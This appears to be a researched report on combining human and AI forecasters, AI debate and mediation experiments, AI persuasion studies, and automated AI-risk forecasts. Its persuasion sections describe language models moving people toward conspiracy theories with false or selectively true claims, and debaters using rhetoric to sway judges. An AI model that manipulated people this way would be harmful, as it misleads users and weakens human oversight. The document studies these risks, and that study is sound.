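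Yáñez and colleagues tried this on a task in which 171 neuroscientists had to tell real summaries of research from versions with altered results. Three versions of Meta's Llama 2 model did slightly better than the scientists, but adding a scientist's answer still improved every combination of models, because people and models found different questions difficult. The researchers chose this version of the task because the models were not too far ahead on it. They expect the benefit to shrink as AI improves, and note that a model that was never wrong would not need human help.

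### What can a person add to a better forecaster?

This is now a practical question in forecasting because AI systems working alone have roughly caught up with superforecasters by one measure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A weaker forecaster can still help a stronger one if they make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a weaker forecaster who makes different mistakes can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats the group's errors.

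A standard result in statistics shows how different the mistakes have to be. Suppose that an AI's forecasts are typically off by 10 points and a person's by 20, and that neither is biased towards high or low numbers. The most accurate weighted average gives the person a share of

(a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

where a is the AI's typical error, b is the person's, and r is the correlation between their errors.

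| Correlation between errors | Best weight for the person | Typical error of the best average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10 |

A person who is half as accurate as the AI can help only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5 (or a/b in general), and even then not by much. Giving the person too much weight is worse than leaving them out. For example, if their errors are unrelated, averaging the two estimates raises the typical error to 11.2. This may happen in many trials, where the person makes the final decision and gives their own opinion far more weight than its accuracy justifies.

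One small forecasting trial had mixed results. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast events on Polymarket, a prediction market. They worked in teams of three, some with one of four AI models and some without, but each person gave their own forecast. Ming later divided the 42 people who had AI into three types by how they had used it.

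| Forecasters | Number | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned with the AI did better than the best model alone, which scored 0.046. They came close to the market price but did not beat it, although Ming writes that they matched or exceeded it. They tended to explore what might break the usual pattern, and left data analysis to the model. They also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's perspectives. The nine who instead looked for confirmation would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores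 0.25.

Overall, however, the 42 people with AI scored about 0.136 on average, only slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. Because Ming sorted people by their behaviour afterwards, the trial does not show that teaching someone to work like the successful nine would make them as accurate. Copying the market price would also have given a score close to that of the nine, and Ming does not say whether participants could see the price. Ming calls the trial a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

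In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objects that claims of parity between AI and superforecasters rely on superforecasters who worked mostly alone in July 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions with teammates and revise often, and both practices improved accuracy in the tournament. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company argues that the best approach is to combine superforecasters with AI. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the conclusion also fits the finding that pairs do best when the person is at least as skilled as the AI.

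If so, the advantage may not last. Schoenegger and colleagues draw a comparison with chess, where people were much better than computers before 1994, improved computers' play as their partners for about ten years, and then fell far behind. But forecasting is less self-contained than chess. A forecaster may know things that an AI cannot look up, such as what a company's staff say in private, and someone still has to decide which questions are worth asking.

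With contested risks, it is hard to know whether a person or an AI forecasts better. As with extremising, there are no past AI catastrophes to show how much weight each should get. People then have to decide for themselves how far to trust the AI, and they may trust it less when they dislike its answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the author describes asking two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, which the author supports. They answered 1% and 2.2%, and the author decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at. That is a reasonable argument, since AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have. But the author also admits to rejecting the AI forecasters "the first time they really challenge my worldview", just after predicting that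 other people would be too stubborn to trust them.

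## Do AI debaters and mediators help people judge disputed claims?

A probability alone, such as an AI forecaster's answer of 1%, gives a doubtful reader little reason to change their mind. AI debaters and mediators try to supply reasons. Debaters argue opposite sides of a question in front of a person who decides between them, and mediators draft statements that a divided group can accept. In experiments, debate has modestly improved people's judgement of factual claims. Mediation has brought groups closer together, mostly on policy questions that have no correct answer.

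### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue over their answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one side can win, which rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose an AI system defends a false conclusion with a twenty-step argument that contains one error. A judge who has time to check only one step will probably miss it. If an opposing AI says that the error is in step 13, the judge can check just that step. The proposal to use AI debaters depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

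Debate works only if the opponent can find the error and the judge recognises it once someone points it out, and neither is guaranteed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes "obfuscated arguments", in which the opponent can only guess which step is false. For example, if an argument has twenty independent steps, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 36%. The opponent can rightly doubt the conclusion but have no particular weak step to show the judge. Many arguments about AI catastrophe are long enough for this to matter.

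Early experiments gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about long texts. Longer debates between skilled humans did help, but according to the DeepMind paper, they no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge 121 claims that scientific papers could confirm or refute. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

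Each person gave an initial answer, then either questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or consulted a single copy that argued for one side. The single copy argued for the correct answer about half the time. The table shows the percentage of people's initial and final answers that were correct.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
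| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. The sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so people with sceptical views about the pandemic were not necessarily wrong about these claims. Their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with a single adviser, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

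In the mainstream group, debate corrected about 43% of initially wrong answers, and the single adviser corrected about 42%. But debate led people to abandon only 13% of their initially right answers, compared with 36% for the single adviser, so its advantage for this group was in protecting correct beliefs. Across both groups, debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that people had held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had held with high confidence.

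The single adviser did so badly partly because the researchers made it argue for the wrong side half the time. People reached the correct answer in 84% of sessions when it was right, compared with 37% when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, it would outperform debate if it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most attractive when nobody knows how reliable the AI is.

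A more capable adviser can lead people to judge claims less accurately. *Confirmation bias* describes an earlier experiment in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true. As the adviser became stronger, judges agreed with it more often and so became less accurate.

### People who start with the wrong view

A larger experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exoplanets. The researchers first asked people about the general topic, such as whether humans have ever built supersonic aircraft. They then asked a specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the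 two sides, or one copy argued an assigned side. The table shows how many people answered the specific question correctly.

| View of the general topic | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Wrong | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

People who started with the wrong general view improved most, but more than half of them still gave the wrong answer after the debate, which is worse than chance. This group had only 45 people, and its improvement was not statistically significant by itself, although the overall improvement was. Of the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again, 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. With a single adviser, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the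 wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Combining several judges' answers helped further. Carro and colleagues later grouped people who had seen the same debate into threes and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident people. The groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% afterwards. Other participants discussed the debate in a chat room before giving a final answer, but the discussion did not improve their accuracy (63% before it and 62% after). These results fit the forecasting evidence that combining separate judgements is an easy way to improve them.

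On these questions, however, people could have done better, and faster, by asking an AI directly. When the researchers had not instructed them to hold a particular belief, the AI models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges averaged about 80% before seeing any debate. Debate would be more useful on questions where people cannot rely on an AI's direct answer, but researchers would also find it hardest to tell whether debate had worked on those questions.

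### Rhetoric can change the verdict

The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to exploit judges' weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked at what might happen if they were. In their study, 369 people read a debate between AI systems that accused different suspects in a detective story, then decided which of the two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on facts that the reader had already seen. They rewrote the correct and incorrect sides equally often.

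The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That is about as large as the benefit of debate in the COVID-19 experiment. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But a debater trained to win could also learn to select the rhetoric that sways judges.

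People were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This large gap may not be due to speaking order, because the experiment used only four stories and never changed the order within a story. The two stories in which the truth came first may have been easier.

Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who wrote about motive, opportunity or other matters. A debate tool could ask judges to check the evidence behind each argument before they choose, but nobody has yet shown that this would make the other judges more accurate.

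### Mediators and agreement

An AI mediator has a different task, which is to find a statement that people with opposing views will endorse. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
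2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings as if the members had voted.
4. The members rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

People preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% chose the AI's version. The groups were also less divided after the process. Tessler and colleagues report that the original team repeated these findings with a representative sample of the UK population.

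*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found less benefit from an AI that joined the conversation itself. Groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and they felt about equally well heard. The task differed from drafting a joint statement, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that adding an AI to a discussion does not automatically improve it.

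None of these measures concerns accuracy. There is no correct voting age or division of money among charities, so the experiments could not have found an improvement in accuracy even if the process produces one. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also points out that the Habermas Machine gives participants no information and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. Participants may still learn from each other's opinions, which would be a good reason to agree more.

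Choosing statements by predicted support could hide disagreement about AI risk. Suppose five experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from 0.1% to 25%. All five might endorse "AI could pose serious risks and deserves more research", while a statement that the risk is 5% might satisfy none of them. The first statement would win, and none of the experts would have to reconsider their estimate.

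The vague statement could still help a funder. The superforecasters and AI experts in the existential risk tournament agreed on spending priorities although they gave different probabilities, and a mediator might find such agreement quickly. Anyone who wanted a better probability would need to collect the experts' estimates separately and combine them using a method with a record of improving accuracy.

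### Facts persuade people, even when they are false

Debaters and mediators both depend on language models' ability to write convincing arguments. In the largest study of this ability, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with models that tried to change their opinions on 707 political issues. The researchers also used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims the models made.

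The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

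Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

By these averages, the number of inaccurate claims per conversation would rise from about one to between six and seven. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models that make many claims apparently just make more mistakes, and people cannot check two dozen claims during a nine-minute chat.

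Conspiracy theories are a more direct test, because most of them are false. Earlier research found that conversations with AI reduce belief in them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people whose belief fell mostly credited the facts, evidence and logic that the AI had tailored to their theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the same kind of conversation could create false beliefs.

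Researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told an AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale, and how many of the AI's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
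| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

So the method that corrects false beliefs can also instil them. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it. But very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory, and a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

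Developers can also make models less likely to spread false beliefs. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually refused or argued against the theory, and people who talked to it came away 14 points less convinced. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate greatly reduced the harm from its arguments for conspiracy theories and did little to weaken its arguments against them. With that instruction, it didn't argue for the conspiracy theory it had been told to promote in 15% of conversations.

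But GPT-4o could move people towards a false conclusion using mostly true statements. This is a serious problem for contested risks because both sides have plenty of true statements to choose from. An assistant could mention only that the tournament's superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, which would make the experts' higher estimates of risk look better. Or it could mention only that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, which would make the superforecasters' lower estimates look better. Both statements are true, so a fact-checker would approve either answer.

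In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing fact, which is probably the best reason to prefer debate to a single adviser on such questions. This works only if the opponent knows the fact and the judge can see why it matters.

### Experts and questions without a known answer

People can learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of science, logic and probability questions with an AI. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the AI that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, and the researchers found no reliable difference. People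 who discuss the risk of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback on the main question, though they may get some on shorter-term forecasts.

Almost all the evidence in this section comes from students and members of the public. Experts may be harder to mislead about their own subject, since they can spot a false claim or a missing fact. They may also benefit less from debate, which Carro and colleagues suggest helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Rahman and colleagues cite other experiments in which non-experts reached up to 88% accuracy by judging debates about a text they could not read. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk could already list most of the other side's arguments, so a debater would have had less to tell them.

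Researchers have good reason to use questions with known answers. As Carro and colleagues explain, a debate about a subjective question could show that people changed their minds, but not necessarily that their judgement improved. However, questions about contested risks don't have known answers. The judges also had to choose between two statements, one of which was true, while experts on AI risk mostly disagree about a probability. If one debater argued that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and the other that it will not, a judge who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 20% would both side with the second debater. The debate would have to be about the probability, and nobody could say afterwards which debater had been right.

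Forecasting questions that resolve within a few months would be a closer test. Neither the debaters nor the judges would know the answers during the debate, and researchers could ask experts for probabilities before and after it, then score both sets once the questions resolve.

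## How far can AI forecasts of AI risk be trusted?

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. Since September 2026, a public dashboard has shown AI models' estimates of the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity. The short-range record is the main reason to take those estimates seriously, but it is weak evidence about a danger that is rare, possibly decades away, and dependent on AI progress, which human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated.

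### Two contests with people

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses only questions about the future. Researchers who test models on past events can't easily rule out that the models have already seen the answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites such leaks as a reason to distrust earlier claims that language models beat superforecasters.

Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Good Judgment quotes two examples: whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

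The benchmark adjusts the average Brier score, B, for the difficulty of the questions and turns it into an index:

100 × (1 − √B)

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) compares forecasters on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general-purpose language models without special tuning just over 61. Even the best forecasters are therefore a long way from perfect, since a person would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

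*ForecastBench* (2024) reported that expert forecasters beat the best model when the benchmark began. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and gives a final probability.

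However, the people and the AI systems answered different questions. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the human scores come from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The institute warns that its adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

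The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by comparing bots with its professional forecasters on the same questions. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions about events between January and May. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. The table combines results from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

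| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

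On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a lead of 20 points means one team typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the other, such as 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.1% instead of 50%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. But the summer results are compatible with a real lead of about six points for either side, so they don't show that the teams are exactly equal.

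The result also depends on using the best bots. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot, but people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

### How much comes from the market price?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's probability from ten days before forecasts are due. Some models do little more than repeat it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as reporting that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market figure for 26 of 122 questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying every price.

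| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Baseline models that weren't given the market price were hardly more accurate than forecasting 50% every time, and those given the price would have done better by copying it. Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market. This comparison is a little harsh, because the benchmark gives entries an older, less accurate price than the one it scores them against, which is from the day forecasts are due. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed good evidence of beating the market, and that evidence was no longer statistically significant after correcting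 for testing 527 entries at once.

Copying a prediction market is a sensible way to forecast an election. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four platforms, in which events with a stated probability of p% happened about p% of the time, although the study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. For human extinction, however, an AI system has no comparable price to copy or improve on, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

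The best systems do their own research rather than just copy. The forecaster Robert de Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. This would also help with questions about AI risk where there is evidence to find, such as the results of safety tests.

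### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four AI models. The institute picks the eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, then submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

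The table compares AIRO's forecasts of 10 September 2026 with the median answers that experts on the institute's LEAP panel gave to similar questions a few months earlier. A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Event | Deadline | AIRO | LEAP experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | Within 12 months | 0.01% | |
| | 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
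| | 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| | 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | Within 12 months | 0.04% | |
| | 2030 | 1.1% | |
| | 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| | 2100 | 19% | 10% |

AIRO's estimate of AI risk by 2050 is three times the experts'. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves a risk of about 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. This subtraction is only approximate because the figures are medians, but the two groups seem to disagree mainly about AI.

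For 2050, the four models' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The headline figure of 6% is the median, halfway between the middle two estimates, so it would be the same if Opus 5 had answered one in a million. The mean is about 5.3%. Human experts differ far more, but models that learned from much of the same text can agree even when they are wrong.

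The institute calls automated forecasting a "promising supplement" to asking people. It cites the ForecastBench result as a reason to trust the models, and thinks this result gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be the best available. It cautions that AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents cover damage as well as deaths, so $220 billion of damage can count in place of 100,000 deaths.

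However, that result came from specialised forecasting systems, while AIRO selects general-purpose models for their overall ability. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised ones. AIRO's four models can search the web, so they may do better than the untuned models on ForecastBench, but the announcement of parity was not based on tests of these four.

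### Why a good score says little about rare events

Suppose the true chance of an event is 1% and a forecaster says 5%. This error raises the expected Brier score by (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016, the same amount as saying 54% when the true chance is 50%. Few decisions would change because a forecast was 54% instead of 50%, but saying 5% instead of 1% makes a danger look five times as likely as it is.

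The Brier penalty for exaggerating every 1% risk fivefold is also small compared with ordinary differences in skill. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best models, about ten times that penalty. A forecaster who exaggerated these risks could easily make up the loss by doing better on everyday questions.

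Researchers could detect the exaggeration if they had enough rare events to ask about. On a set of independent questions, a forecaster who always says 5% scores better than one who always says 1% only if more than 3% of the events happen. If the true chance of each event is 1%, the forecaster who says 1% will score better on 100 such questions about 92% of the time. A test could use events that are unlikely in any one case but have many cases to observe, such as bank failures or severe storms, but researchers cannot observe 100 separate cases in which AI might kill a tenth of humanity.

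Skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe this forecast, because predicting elections is too different from predicting aliens. An AI catastrophe is less far-fetched, since people can study existing AI systems, but a good record on football and share prices still provides only limited support for an estimate of its probability. In the existential risk tournament of 2022, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was.

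A logarithmic score, such as the one Metaculus uses, penalises errors about small probabilities more heavily than errors of the same size near 50%. The expected penalty for saying 5% instead of 1% is about eight times the penalty for saying 54% instead of 50%. The score also penalises underestimates more than overestimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster should therefore choose a number near the top of their range. This is true of wide ranges, but the number isn't necessarily inflated. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% has an average estimate of about 0.5%, which gives the best expected score and is also the right probability to use in a decision.

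### What if, and because of what?

Policymakers often want to know how a risk would change if something else happened, and AIRO asks its models about this too. On 10 September, the models' median forecast for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

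AI systems have been worse at such conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Alexander, who spoke to staff at the institute, reports that its test about a year earlier found a significant drop in accuracy. The models seemed not to fully understand the questions. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new benchmark to measure this.

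Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, so the answer could be yes even if electing them does no harm.

The same problem could make a safety law look dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be hard to control, and that governments are much more likely to pass the law in that case because they see alarming incidents. Suppose also that the law halves the risk of catastrophe whether or not AI is hard to control.

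| | Chance of this case | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is hard to control | 20% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| AI is easy to control | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

Passing the law regardless of the circumstances would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 2.8% to 1.4%. But the correct conditional forecasts are a 3.5% risk if the law passes and a 1.5% risk if it doesn't, because the law mostly passes when AI is hard to control. A reader who sees only these forecasts might wrongly conclude that the law more than doubles the risk.

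A forecaster can answer the causal question by making a separate forecast for each case, as in the table, and then changing only the law. Ten yes-or-no background factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to work through but which an AI system can handle at modest expense. At least one company does something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also depends on including the right factors. If the forecaster leaves out how hard AI is to control, more calculation will not correct the mistake.

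These difficulties matter for AIRO because its launch paper includes preliminary forecasts that depend on policies. They also affect the factor of 1.42, because faster progress may be dangerous in itself or may be a sign that companies are racing and taking less care. Slowing progress would help in the first case, but might do less in the second if companies stayed just as careless.

A conditional forecast can still be useful when its condition comes true. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, biosecurity experts expected the risk of a large epidemic to rise fivefold if AI gained certain abilities. That condition has partly been met. The experts' estimates fell back close to the original level when they assumed safeguards such as mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Governments could use those forecasts at once, provided the experts were right about the effect of the safeguards.

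### Forecasting AI itself

In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Events with a 5% probability should happen one time in twenty, so this miss proves little by itself, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress many other times. Todd (2026) collects several examples in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

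| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, at an annual rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
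| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks this was partly because people were unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many forecasters, including Todd, predicted a pace between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, which extrapolated from its own benchmark, estimated in the spring that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a wide margin of error. In July, it reported that AI had probably already matched them.

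Alexander notes that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. All these misses could come from a single surprise, the speed of recent progress, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. If there is a bias, AIRO's estimates of risk may also be too low, because they depend on the models' forecasts of how capable AI will become. The near-term correction would probably be modest, since assuming faster progress over six months raised AIRO's estimate of the risk by 2030 by less than half, but a larger mistake about progress by 2050 might matter much more.

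But Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now. A catastrophe depends on what people do with AI and how governments respond, as well as on what AI can do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar point about people who predicted technical progress well. The technical claims in Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. People who took the trends in AI seriously may therefore deserve more trust about AI's future abilities, but not necessarily about whether those abilities will lead to disaster.

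### What can stand in for the outcome?

Researchers can partly make up for the missing outcome by looking for earlier signs. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions about AI risk, to find the questions whose answers would be most informative.

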